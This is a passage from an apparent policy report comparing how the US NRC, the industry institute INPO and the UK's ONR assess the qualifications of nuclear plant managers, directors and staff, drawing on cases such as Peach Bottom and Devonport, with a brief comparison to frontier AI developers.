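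The guidelines asked each applicant for a reasoned and consistent plan of its organization, on the principle that producing one was evidence of sound administration. That is fairly weak evidence, since a company can hire someone to write a good plan. The NRC published the guidelines for voluntary use and intended to add them to its Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to review applications.

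Section 13.1.1 of that manual now covers corporate management. The current version, the NRC's *Management and Technical Support Organization* (2016), is meant to ensure that corporate managers are "involved with, informed of, and dedicated to" safety from design through operation. Applicants do not have to comply with it, but they must identify where they depart from it and explain why their alternative is acceptable.

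An applicant for an operating licence provides organization charts and explains how the nuclear part of the company relates to the rest. The applicant also states the education and experience required of its technical support managers, in fields such as engineering, chemistry, maintenance, training and quality assurance. NRC reviewers consider whether too much work falls on too few people. They also check that the applicant will control its main contractors rather than simply rely on them, as Metropolitan Edison did.

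The most specific criterion for an executive requires the applicant to identify the corporate officer responsible for nuclear activities and promise that this officer will have no ancillary responsibilities that might distract from nuclear safety. A company that also runs gas plants and a retail business would therefore have one senior officer dedicated to its reactors, but the criterion does not establish that the officer understands them.

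Another criterion is a commitment that members of the management and technical support organizations will meet or exceed the qualifications endorsed in Regulatory Guide 1.8. The commitment sets qualifications for a post only if the endorsed standard has a matching post. In Cooper's table, the plant manager and the radiation protection manager each have a match, but the entry for the corporate officer with direct responsibility for the plant is "N/A". That officer is the vice president for nuclear, who is also the company's chief nuclear officer and reports to the chief executive.

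When asked about their organization, applicants tend to describe who is responsible for what. UniStar Nuclear Services' *Conduct of Operations* (2008), part of the application for a third reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York State, gives the president of UniStar Nuclear Energy ultimate responsibility for the plant's design, construction, testing, quality assurance and operation. Managers could delegate tasks only in writing and to someone with documented qualifications, and they remained accountable for the result. UniStar also separated the new reactor's organization from that of the two existing units, so that one team could concentrate on building and the other on operating. These arrangements are sensible, but they would work much better if the president knew enough to recognize a contractor's mistakes.

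### When a plant changes hands

The NRC reviews management again when a licence passes to a new company. Under section 50.80 (eCFR, *Transfer of licenses*), nobody may transfer control of a reactor licence, directly or indirectly, without the NRC's written consent. The application must cover the new holder's technical and financial qualifications, much as an original application would. A merger between parent companies can count as an indirect transfer even if the same subsidiary still runs the plant.

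According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers*, the technical review draws on the regulations, section 13.1.1 of the review plan and the ANSI standard for plant staff. Reviewers focus on what the transfer will change, because the NRC accepted the existing organization when it first licensed the plant. This saves work and makes sense if the company has kept its expertise, but a review of the proposed changes could miss that weaker managers have replaced experienced ones over the years. The 2014 draft instructions for reviewing plant staff deal with this by assuming that someone evaluated any safety-related changes at the time.

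In 2023 the energy company Vistra sought approval to take over Energy Harbor's reactors. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* covers the transfer, which involved Energy Harbor's four reactors at Beaver Valley, Davis-Besse and Perry, and Vistra's own two at Comanche Peak in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves transfer of licences* reported that the NRC concluded Vistra was technically and financially qualified and that no foreign entity owned, controlled or dominated the plants. Vistra's technical qualifications were relatively easy to establish because it already operated Comanche Peak.

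### Directors

No NRC regulation appears to require a director to have nuclear expertise. The board's knowledge could in principle affect whether a company is technically qualified, but section 13.1.1 does not list it among the things reviewers should assess. Section 50.33 requires a corporate applicant to give the names, addresses and citizenship of its directors and principal officers, but the NRC may not learn whether any director has worked in a nuclear plant.

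Nationality matters because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts foreign ownership, control or domination of reactors. The NRC's *Final Standard Review Plan on Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (1999) sets out how staff apply the restriction to new licences and transfers. Staff did not presume foreign control at any fixed percentage of ownership. According to the NRC (2016), the agency had never approved an application with more than 50% foreign ownership, except in one unusual case where US citizens owned most of the foreign parent's stock.

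A company with a significant foreign shareholder can propose a negation action plan, which limits the shareholder's influence over nuclear safety and security. The measures can include reserving the chair and the senior nuclear posts for US citizens, giving particular directors specific oversight duties, or passing special board resolutions. The NRC is prepared to influence who sits on a board and what they do, but for reasons of national security.

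Congress loosened the restriction on foreign ownership in 2024. The NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) implements the change for owners from 37 countries, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan and India. Turkey is not on the list because of US sanctions. A company from one of the 37 can now own a US reactor outright if the NRC determines that the licence would not harm national security or public health and safety. The Federal Register's *Exceptions from Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) confirmed the rule's effective date of 7 July 2026. The new owner must still be technically qualified, but the rule adds no test of its directors' knowledge.

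The current overhaul of reactor licensing seems unlikely to add one either. The NRC's main proposal, unveiled in July 2026, is more than 550 pages long. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarizes 17 key provisions, none of which covers manager or director qualifications. One provision would tie the detail required in construction permit applications more closely to the findings the NRC must make, including those in section 50.40.

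The NRC considers directors' nationality but not their expertise, partly because Congress wrote the foreign ownership restriction into the statute. Citizenship is also much easier to check. To test expertise, the NRC would first have to decide what directors need to know, and whether all of them need to know it or only some. Britain's ONR has gone further and publishes expectations for licensees' boards.

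## INPO: accreditation of training and peer pressure on executives

Through INPO, American utilities judge one another's management more closely than the NRC does. INPO accredits training programmes, rates how well each plant is run and reports the results to chief executives. Federal regulation recognizes the accreditation, but the ratings are a private arrangement among the companies and can have effects at board level.

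### Why the utilities founded INPO

Before Three Mile Island, the quality of training varied greatly between utilities. Many spent most of their training money on licensed operators and gave other workers little attention, according to a chronology that INPO compiled in September 1985. The Kemeny Commission recommended accredited training institutions in October 1979. That December, President Carter asked INPO, then newly formed, to develop a programme for upgrading and accrediting training.

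The utilities also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), INPO still gives this as the reason for its members' support.

Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. INPO is a non-profit corporation with an operating budget of about $110 million, most of which comes from members' dues. Each company's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it has. Chief executives of member companies sit on the board with INPO's own chief executive. The bylaws require at least two directors to have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear power station, which is more than the NRC requires of the board of a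 company that runs one. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises the board.

INPO has about 305 permanent employees. It also borrows staff from utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time, and they make up about a third of its technical staff. For shorter jobs, such as plant evaluations, it expected to borrow about 650 people in 2025. An engineer who spends two weeks examining another plant brings expertise that a permanent inspector may lack. She also takes ideas back to her own plant, which she knows engineers from other plants will soon examine.

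### How a plant gets its training accredited

INPO accredits training programmes and does not certify the people who complete them. A plant typically has 12 programmes, covering operators, maintenance workers, chemistry and radiation protection technicians, and engineers. The accreditation process has kept the same outline since the 1980s. *INPO Accreditation Training* (Persensky, 1985), which an NRC official wrote after INPO held a training session for the agency's staff, describes the process. INPO also described it in a charter and a brochure that year.

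The utility first evaluates its own training against INPO's objectives and criteria, which are based on the systems approach to training. It corrects the weaknesses it finds and sends INPO a report. This step depends on the utility's candour, and most early reports did not accurately describe the deficiencies.

A team of INPO staff and specialists from other utilities then reads the self-evaluation and the plant's reports of recent events, and visits the plant for five days. There they study the job analyses and lesson plans, sit in on classes, and interview trainers and plant staff. They meet every day to compare findings and generally hold an exit meeting on the Friday. The team writes a report, and the utility responds to each finding.

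The case then goes to the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. Its members read the documents, then question the utility's senior managers, plant managers and training managers in person. An executive who has paid no attention to training may find this uncomfortable. Few other formal training requirements in the US system directly involve senior management.

Five members of the board hear each case. Under the 1985 charter, two came from utilities, one from industrial training outside the nuclear industry and one from higher education, and the NRC nominated the fifth. Accreditation required three votes, so the two utility members could not approve a programme by themselves, and the other three could approve or refuse one against their wishes. INPO's Jeff Place says the panel still has a majority from outside the nuclear utilities and is drawn from a pool that now numbers 16 to 24 (Gallier,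 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). The charter let INPO's president choose the pool's members after consulting the board's chairman.

The board can award accreditation or defer it until the utility fixes specified problems. If an accredited programme develops significant problems, the board can put it on probation or withdraw accreditation. Programmes come up for renewal every six years. In 1985 the interval was four years, with a written status report after two.

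Persensky had several doubts about the process. The board had not yet deferred any programme, because INPO sent it only those that INPO expected to pass. INPO checked whether a utility tested its trainees but did not require the tests to match the learning objectives, so a plant could teach its operators to recognize a coolant leak, test them on something else and still qualify for accreditation. INPO also let utilities certify that their own trainees met the NRC's entry requirements. The NRC's own examination covers some of these gaps for licensed operators, but mechanics and chemistry technicians do not take it.

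The industry and INPO redesigned the process over nine months in a project called "re-imagining accreditation", and began phasing in the changes in 2020. USA, an alliance of nuclear plant operators, said that four member stations due for reviews of their operations training that year would not have to submit a self-evaluation report and would appear before the board remotely. INPO was also considering whether one visit could cover all 12 of a plant's programmes instead of the usual six, and two stations volunteered to try it. The independent board and the accreditation criteria stayed the same.

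INPO wanted to move effort from paperwork to learning. The loss of the self-evaluation report may not matter much, given how unreliable the early ones were. But writing one made a utility look for its own faults before anyone else did, and a good team visit does not replace that.

Palisades, a single-reactor plant in Michigan, closed in May 2022. Its new owner, Holtec, later decided to restart it, and the plant had to rebuild its training almost from nothing. From October 2023, a team led by the reactor supplier Westinghouse, with over 50 senior trainers, gave more than 178,000 hours of instruction. In 2025 INPO accredited the plant's training in operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and engineering, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation*.

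The arrangement resembles Metropolitan Edison's before the Three Mile Island accident, but INPO's rules make the utility as responsible for contracted training as if its own employees had delivered it. Accreditation therefore gives an owner like Holtec a reason to check the training it buys.

### How accreditation became a way to comply with the law

Section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a law mainly about disposing of spent fuel, gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations or other appropriate guidance on the training and qualification of plant staff. The NRC and its critics spent most of the next decade arguing over whether guidance was enough.

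In February 1984 the NRC's staff proposed a regulation. Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's retiring president, told the commissioners that it would "end the march to excellence". The industry argued that utilities would settle for whatever minimum the NRC set and lose interest in the higher standard they were developing. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky was unconvinced and wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

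The NRC's history of its training rules and Lochbaum's *Nuclear Worker Training* (2016) disagree about which side won the commissioners' vote that June. But by March 1985, the industry had most of what it wanted. The NRC issued a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation programme and put off new rules for two years, provided that utilities kept their promises.

INPO had good reason to hurry because Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had introduced a bill to create a national training academy. In September 1985 INPO set up its own, the National Academy for Nuclear Training. Zack Pate, who had succeeded Wilkinson, said that INPO would publicly identify utilities that missed its deadlines and that they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment". Within five months INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites.

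Public Citizen, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, thought Congress had demanded binding rules. Its first lawsuit failed because it came too late to challenge the 1985 policy statement and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal of a petition for rulemaking. The NRC's revised statement of November 1988 gave Public Citizen a new decision to challenge, and it sued again within 60 days. In April 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC had to establish requirements, and that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this". The Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal.

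The commissioners still wanted to keep INPO's programme. After rejecting the staff's prescriptive draft in 1991, they asked for a rule that covered the same jobs as accreditation and used the same systems approach. That rule, section 50.120, took effect in 1993. In the notice announcing it, the NRC said a utility could comply by keeping its accreditation and using the accredited programme effectively. A utility may also comply without accreditation, but then the NRC inspects its training directly.

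Public Citizen's victory made the training duty enforceable, although the NRC expected the rule to change nothing in the accredited programmes. A utility that let its training lapse after 1993 would break a federal regulation, whereas before it would only have departed from a policy that the NRC encouraged.

The rulemaking also removed a reference to managers. The 1985 policy statement included the category "on-site technical staff and managers", and the draft rule had a similar one. Commenters objected that managers were not part of INPO's current programme. The NRC renamed the category "engineering support personnel", to match INPO's new title, and said the range of people covered was unchanged.

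Losing accreditation does not automatically put a plant in breach of the rule, because the board's standard of excellence is higher than the legal minimum. When the board puts a programme on probation, NRC staff read INPO's report on site and decide whether the problems affect safety. If they find nothing significant, the NRC may take no further action. If the board withdraws accreditation, the NRC asks the utility to explain the circumstances. It inspects immediately if the systems approach has broken down or safety is at stake, and it can then issue orders.

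### Plant ratings and the chief executive

Besides accrediting training, INPO evaluates how well each plant is run. It visits roughly every two years, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit. A full review has traditionally involved 18 to 25 people, who examine maintenance, engineering, leadership and safety culture, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO then gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive.

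The ratings are confidential, but chief executives have seen how their companies compare. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an annual conference where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives the latest ratings for each utility by name. A chief executive could easily ignore a critical paragraph in a technical report, but a bad mark was much harder to ignore in front of the people whose opinion he probably valued most, especially when they knew that his plant could ruin their business.

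Poor ratings can also cost money. Most plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own collectively. Its members have instructed INPO to give the insurer copies of its evaluations, and the results affect their premiums. This matters within a company because a finance director can understand a higher premium without knowing how to judge a maintenance programme.

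Between visits, INPO monitors performance data and sorts plants by how much attention they need. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of plants were in the category needing the least attention, and that INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. At the other end, a plant in "special focus" must follow a recovery plan with help from INPO and other utilities.

If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter up with the company's chief executive, and then with the company's board of directors if necessary. INPO can also call the company before INPO's own board, where the company's chief executive must explain the problem to other chief executives. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, but it cannot fine a utility or shut down a reactor.

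### What INPO expects of senior leaders

INPO also evaluates head offices, which the NRC seldom does. Every six years a team reviews a utility's corporate management against written standards, including *Principles for excellence in corporate performance* (2017), and INPO checks progress about halfway between reviews. The team looks at the utility's strategy for its plants, support for major modifications, risk management and independent oversight of each station's performance. The reviews do not establish whether any particular executive understands a reactor.

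INPO tries to fill that gap with courses. Its academy teaches leadership to everyone from first-line supervisors to senior executives. It runs a four-week reactor technology course with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for utility executives from outside the nuclear business, and a course with Emory University's business school for newly appointed directors of nuclear utilities. INPO also briefs boards on their plants' performance when they invite it to.

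A new chief executive who has spent her career in gas pipelines could therefore learn in a month how a reactor works and what can go wrong. That is far less training than a senior operator candidate gets, but she only needs to know enough to recognize when the chief nuclear officer's explanation is inadequate, not enough to operate the controls. The 12 accredited programmes do not include these courses, and no NRC rule requires executives or directors to take them.

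### Peach Bottom

The hardest public test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors in southern Pennsylvania. Philadelphia Electric operated the plant and owned it jointly with three other utilities.

INPO had known for some time that the plant was badly run. In a January letter that followed a study in December 1985, Pate told the company's chairman, John Everett, that standards of performance were "unacceptably low". The *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a campaign group formed around Three Mile Island, lists 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. Evaluators had found problems in operations, maintenance and radiation protection, and caught workers reading unauthorized material on duty. Pate warned that the pattern would not change unless Everett acted.

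The NRC had seen similar signs. In June 1986 it proposed a $200,000 penalty for violations caused by the errors of four licensed operators. Its executive director wrote to the company's chairman about the staff's inattention to detail and generally complacent attitude, according to an NRC account of the enforcement history. By then INPO and the NRC had both warned the chairman, and the two reactors remained in service.

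On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. By 31 March it had confirmed enough of this to order Philadelphia Electric that day to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to an NRC notice to other licensees. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that operators had also left the control room area unattended at times.

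The operators were licensed, so they had passed the NRC's examination. The problem was their conduct and the managers who had tolerated it. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) listed plant and corporate management's failure to identify and correct the problem among the reasons for the shutdown.

Philadelphia Electric drafted, then revised, a plan to reorganize its management. On 11 January 1988 Pate strongly criticized the company's management and the revised plan, according to TMIA. INPO called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and Pate wrote of a "major breakdown in the management of a nuclear facility". On 29 January Philadelphia Electric (1988) assured the NRC that it was acting on the recommendations in Pate's letter and had a mandate from its board to correct the plant's problems. Five days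 later the company's president, John Austin, resigned (TMIA, 2019).

In August the NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, and the company decided not to contest it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The NRC's staff had also proposed action against the individual members of the shift crews. In April 1989, two years after the shutdown order, the commissioners voted to allow a restart, with one abstaining because he had once served on the company's board. By then the shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

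INPO diagnosed the trouble more than a year before the shutdown and told the right person, but Pate did not get the change he wanted while the reactors were running and earning money. His criticism in 1988 had much more effect, but by then the company was losing millions of dollars a month and needed the NRC's permission to restart. Any board would find it hard to keep a president whom the industry's own institute had condemned in those circumstances, though INPO's opinion got most of its force from the NRC's order.

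### Why peer pressure works, and when it might not

Rees's title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island. Each company's future depended on the worst operator in the country, however well the company ran its own plants. Rees called the resulting arrangement "communitarian regulation". The utilities agreed on standards of good practice, opened their plants to one another and came to treat a poor performer as a threat to the group. By his account, managers gradually accepted the standards as part of their profession, and complied for that reason as well as from fear of a bad rating.

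His explanation depends on conditions that many industries lack. The companies must all face the risk that customers or governments will punish them for one company's accident. There must be few enough of them for their leaders to know each other, and they must be willing to share information. When Rees wrote, most US utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by explaining to another utility how they had fixed a pump. INPO's early leaders and many of its staff had also served in the nuclear navy, which gave them common ideas about discipline and technical competence. Finally, the industry's body needs the backing of a government regulator that can take actions it cannot, and Rees saw Peach Bottom as evidence of this.

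Some of these conditions have weakened. Utilities in parts of the country now compete to sell electricity, although INPO forbids members to use its information for commercial advantage and says they still value sharing it. New reactor companies are a bigger change, because many are start-ups with private investors and designs they want to keep secret, and they compete directly with each other. Most frontier AI developers would be in the same position in any equivalent body.

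Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, thought it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled its rules for microreactors. Place told Camacho that the whole industry is at risk if its members do not come together, the same argument that had persuaded the utilities in 1979. INPO has signed non-disclosure agreements with several developers so that they can talk to it without giving away their designs.

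In July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Others may follow as they get closer to operating a plant and having to insure it. But a start-up with one small reactor and impatient investors has less to lose from a bad reputation among its peers than a utility that expects to run reactors for another forty years.

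### Secrecy, dependence and deference

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out how INPO rates it. Members may not distribute INPO's reports outside their companies, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. When the NRC reviews a programme on probation, its public inspection report does not mention the programme's accreditation status. Pate could therefore use the January letter to tell the chairman that Peach Bottom's standards were unacceptable, without the plant's neighbours hearing about it.

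INPO replies that secrecy makes its evaluations honest. A shift supervisor will talk more freely about a colleague's mistakes if the conversation cannot end up in a newspaper or a courtroom, and evaluators can be blunter. NRC inspectors may read the reports at the plant, and if INPO learns that a utility has broken a federal regulation without reporting it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. The argument for secrecy is reasonable for interviews and detailed findings, but less convincing for the overall rating or a programme's probation, which INPO could publish without exposing anyone who had spoken in confidence. Pate himself thought in 1985 that public embarrassment would help.

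The utilities also pay for INPO, lend it staff and choose its president. Place responds that the chief executives on INPO's board expect it to be demanding. These executives do benefit when INPO is strict with other companies' plants, and a bad rating for one utility does not hurt the others. They have less reason to want strictness when INPO considers a standard that would be expensive for all of them. The outside majority on accreditation panels gives some protection, but those panels cover only training.

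The most serious criticism concerns the NRC's reliance on INPO. The agency monitors accreditation instead of routinely inspecting training programmes. The NRC's *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2004) states that the agency carried out no special inspections of training programmes during 2003, although it evaluated the continuing training of licensed operators more than 35 times. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak, to INPO".

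The NRC responds that it watches the process closely and can inspect any programme whenever it has cause. In 2003 its staff attended six of the accrediting board's meetings and saw 21 sessions. They found the members well prepared and sceptical of glowing reports. But an observer once heard members ask INPO's staff, just before the utility came in, what harm probation would do to the plant. The NRC raised this with INPO, because the board is supposed to judge the training without regard to the consequences for the utility.

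David Lochbaum, a regular critic who was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, judged the training considerably broader and better than before Three Mile Island. But he also described an owner that had dropped training for some refuelling tasks, after which untrained workers failed to fit the head of a reactor vessel properly. INPO's evaluations also did not prevent the severe corrosion that workers found in the reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2002.

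The NRC now plans to rely on the industry even more. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview with Camacho, and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. INPO may well judge a plant's management more thoroughly than the NRC does, but it could not change Peach Bottom's management until the NRC had shut the plant down. With fewer inspectors on site, the NRC would also take longer to discover problems like the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom.

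## The UK requirement for suitably qualified and experienced persons

In Britain, the company that runs a reactor decides who is competent to operate it. ONR's standard licence conditions require the licensee to ensure that only a "suitably qualified and experienced person", or SQEP, does work that may affect safety. The conditions set no minimum years of experience, and ONR does not examine or license reactor operators as the NRC does. The same SQEP standard applies to fitters, plant managers and, under ONR's guidance, directors, but the strictest formal controls apply to the people who directly supervise the plant.

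### What the licence conditions require

Four of the 36 standard conditions deal most directly with competence and staffing. The table summarises their text in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017).

| Condition | What the licensee must do | What ONR can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10, training | Make and implement adequate arrangements to train everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety | Require its approval for any part of the arrangements |
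| 12, competent persons | Make and implement adequate arrangements so that only SQEPs perform duties that may affect safety, and appoint duly authorised persons where appropriate | Require its approval for any part of the arrangements, and stop an unfit duly authorised person from acting |
| 26, control and supervision | Ensure that SQEPs appointed for the purpose control and supervise all operations that may affect safety | Enforce the condition, but not require approval of arrangements in advance |
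| 36, organisational capability | Provide enough money and people, and control any change to the organisation that may affect safety | Require its approval for any part of the arrangements, and halt a change |

"Operations" include maintenance, testing and the storage of radioactive waste, as well as running a reactor. Condition 10 covers people on the site, whereas Condition 12 covers any duty that may affect the site's operations, wherever the person works. An analyst at head office who writes part of the safety case must therefore be a SQEP.

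ONR can specify which parts of a licensee's arrangements need its approval, such as the procedure for appointing duly authorised persons. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee cannot change it without further approval. The licensee can write and revise the rest by itself.

A duly authorised person controls and supervises the operations that matter most to safety. The licensee appoints this person, and Condition 12 does not require ONR's agreement. But if ONR notifies the licensee that it considers the person unfit, the licensee must ensure that they stop acting in that role. ONR has a similar veto over members of the nuclear safety committee, which advises the licensee under Condition 13. The committee has at least seven members, including someone independent of the licensee's operation, and the licensee must send ONR each member's qualifications and experience. The standard conditions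 do not give ONR this veto over a plant manager or chief executive unless that person also holds one of these roles.

Condition 26 is stricter than the others in that it forbids any operation that may affect safety unless an appointed SQEP controls and supervises it, rather than asking for "adequate arrangements". A licensee with excellent procedures would still breach it if nobody competent was in charge of such an operation. ONR's *LC 26* (2025), a guide for inspectors, defines control as making sure that work follows the plans and instructions, and supervision as watching and guiding the people who do it. If a contractor breaches a licence condition, the licensee is also guilty of an offence.

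### How a licensee decides that someone is competent

Suppose a power station needs an engineer to maintain its instruments, including those in the guard lines, the circuits that shut the reactor down automatically when a measurement leaves its safe range. The licensee must first identify this as a role that may affect safety and work out what it involves. ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) recommends starting from sources such as the safety case, plant procedures and operating experience, and covering faults and severe accidents as well as normal running. If the safety case relies on a monthly test to reveal a failed circuit, the engineer must be able to carry out that test and recognise the failure.

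The licensee then lists the competences the role requires. For this post they would include technical knowledge of the circuits, and ONR also expects licensees to consider decision-making, communication and willingness to challenge others. The method is essentially the systems approach to training that American licensees use.

The successful applicant has spent ten years maintaining instruments at a chemical works. She knows the equipment but has never worked on a reactor. The licensee compares her abilities with the list and trains her where she falls short. It may waive training she does not need, but ONR expects waivers to be rare and still wants the licensee to assess her to the same or an equivalent standard.

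A written exam can test whether a maintenance technician understands how circuits work, but not whether she can repair one. ONR therefore expects the method of assessment to suit the skill. The result should indicate how she will perform on the job, depend as little as possible on the assessor's opinion, and be repeatable. The assessor should preferably be someone other than her trainer. Her line manager is immediately responsible for her competence but also needs the maintenance done on time, so an independent assessor is a useful safeguard.

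Suppose a candidate passes her assessment on most of the instruments but not on the guard lines. The licensee can let her start work but bar her from the guard lines until she passes on those, an example ONR gives. A fixed minimum of experience cannot make this distinction, because it only measures how many months she has worked.

Two years later the licensee wants her to supervise maintenance on the guard lines, and decides that the post needs a duly authorised person. She has to show that she knows the plant and its safety case. ONR's guide *Licence Condition 12*, reissued in January 2026, says that the assessment should be challenging and that SQEPs should conduct it. If she passes, she receives a letter of appointment that sets out any limits on what she may do. Her name goes on a register with her authorised duties, qualifications, training and experience. The licensee must keep the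 records it makes under the licence conditions for 30 years, unless ONR approves a different period.

How often a licensee reassesses the people it has appointed should depend on how important their tasks are to safety, how rarely they perform them and how quickly the skills fade. There are few fixed numbers, although the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association wants control-room operators to spend at least five days a year on a simulator. If someone no longer meets the standard, the licensee can restrict their duties or withdraw the appointment.

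An ONR inspector visiting the station can read her records and check that her letter is in date. The inspector can also walk round the plant with her, ask her to explain her job and compare her answer with her written role profile. A poor answer would count against the licensee's arrangements, because ONR is assessing those arrangements and not awarding her a qualification.

### The nuclear baseline

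A licensee also keeps a nuclear baseline, a record of the structure, posts and competences it needs to operate safely, because assessing people one at a time does not show whether it has enough of them. The Safety Directors Forum, a group of safety directors from the UK nuclear industry, calls the baseline a significant part of the "safety case for the organisation" in *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025).

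ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) rejects using seniority to decide which roles belong in the baseline. A licensee must include roles below supervisor level, because the people in them work on safety equipment, and must also include headquarters roles. The baseline has to cover more than the minimum crew needed to keep a plant safely shut down.

The people who fill a licensee's posts also need enough time to do the work. Licensees allow for leave, sickness and training by estimating the proportion of time that someone is available. If a station has enough full-time instrument work for four engineers and each is available 80% of the time, it needs five. One person may hold several roles, but should not both run an activity and oversee it. When someone is away for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal assessment of the risk. A licensee with a vacancy should be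 able to explain how it is coping, perhaps by postponing work or hiring a contractor, and how it will fill the post.

### Assessing a reorganisation before it happens

Condition 36 requires a licensee to treat a reorganisation somewhat like a change to the reactor. The Safety Directors Forum illustrates the danger of reorganising with the example of Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia. Esso transferred key experts away from the plant without adequately considering what might happen in their absence, and a fatal fire and explosion followed.

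Suppose our licensee proposes to move two of the station's five instrument engineers to a central team that serves several sites. Under ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), the licensee should first classify the proposal by how badly safety could suffer if the move were poorly planned or carried out, without counting any precautions. The assessment might find that only one of the remaining three engineers can work on the guard lines. The licensee could then train a second person before anyone moves, or keep one of the two engineers at the station. A competent person has to approve the change before it starts. The licensee should monitor the effects afterwards and, where possible, be able to reverse the change. For a highly significant change, it should also seek the nuclear safety committee's advice.

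ONR can order the licensee to halt a change without waiting for an accident or for someone to prove incompetent. The licensee then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

A company could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting one large reorganisation into many small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing", so inspectors look at the combined effect of related changes. ONR also expects the staff who run the process to have specific training in it, and warns licensees not to assume that senior people are competent to run it because of their rank. The process also applies to changes on the board and in the executive team.

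Replacing someone like-for-like does not normally trigger the process, because Condition 12 already requires the new person to be competent. This is sensible, since a large site replaces people all the time. But a company could replace a series of very good engineers with barely adequate ones, and each appointment would pass. The baseline would show the same number of competent people as before. ONR does expect a wider assessment when several changes affect the same area, which helps if someone notices the pattern.

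### Judgement instead of fixed years

The turbine engineer fell four months short of the American minimum, but a British licensee would compare his abilities with the demands of the post. It could appoint him now with restricted duties, or still refuse him after two years if he could not explain the safety case. The same approach works for a fuel factory or a waste store, where years at a power station might be of little use.

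The British and American systems differ less for managers than for control room operators. American employers also usually fill management posts without an outside examination, but British control room operators have to satisfy their own company rather than a government examiner.

The British approach depends heavily on the licensee's honesty. A licensee that is short of engineers has a reason to set an easier test, and its judgement that someone is competent is easier to dispute than a four-month shortfall against a fixed experience requirement. ONR's main safeguard is inspection, but it inspects a sample of each licensee's arrangements, and its guidance on Condition 10 expects inspectors to use their discretion. A good deal therefore depends on which records they choose and how well they question people.

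In July 2020 an inspector visited Devonport, the Plymouth dockyard that maintains the navy's submarines. ONR's *LC 10 and 12 compliance inspection* (2020) describes checks on staff the company had moved to other areas during the pandemic, qualifications it had extended because training was disrupted, and whether enough competent people were present each day. The inspector interviewed staff and rated the arrangements in the sampled areas green, meaning adequate.

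ONR's inspection samples can be narrow. In response to a freedom of information request, ONR (2026) disclosed that four inspections at Devonport in the previous 24 months had covered the training or competence of the licensee's staff. All four focused on people who designed, maintained or operated dockside cranes. ONR had not inspected the competence records of any relevant contractor at the site in that period. ONR directs inspectors towards the greatest risks, so the focus on cranes may well have been justified, but most of the site's competence arrangements appear to have gone two years without a direct check.

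### When the arrangements fall short

BAE Systems Marine builds nuclear submarines at Barrow-in-Furness. In December 2014 ONR served an improvement notice on the company, a legal order to correct a failing by a deadline. According to ONR's *Improvement Notice served on BAE Systems Marine Ltd* (2014), the company had failed to demonstrate that only SQEPs performed duties that might affect safety at its Devonshire Dock Complex. In an inspection, ONR and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator had found that the company had not kept earlier promises to improve.

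The company had until the end of 2015 to put things right and had to report its progress to ONR. ONR would make sure that interim arrangements protected specific nuclear work. ONR's announcement did not mention an accident or an incompetent worker. A licensee can break Condition 12 by failing to show that its people are competent, even if they all are.

Six years later the company was again improving its arrangements under Conditions 10 and 12 in response to ONR findings. ONR (2023) reported that the programme had fallen behind during 2020, that the company had relied on temporary arrangements for longer than expected, and that its arrangements still needed to be more stable and visible. When a licensee designs its own remedy, the work can also more easily fall behind.

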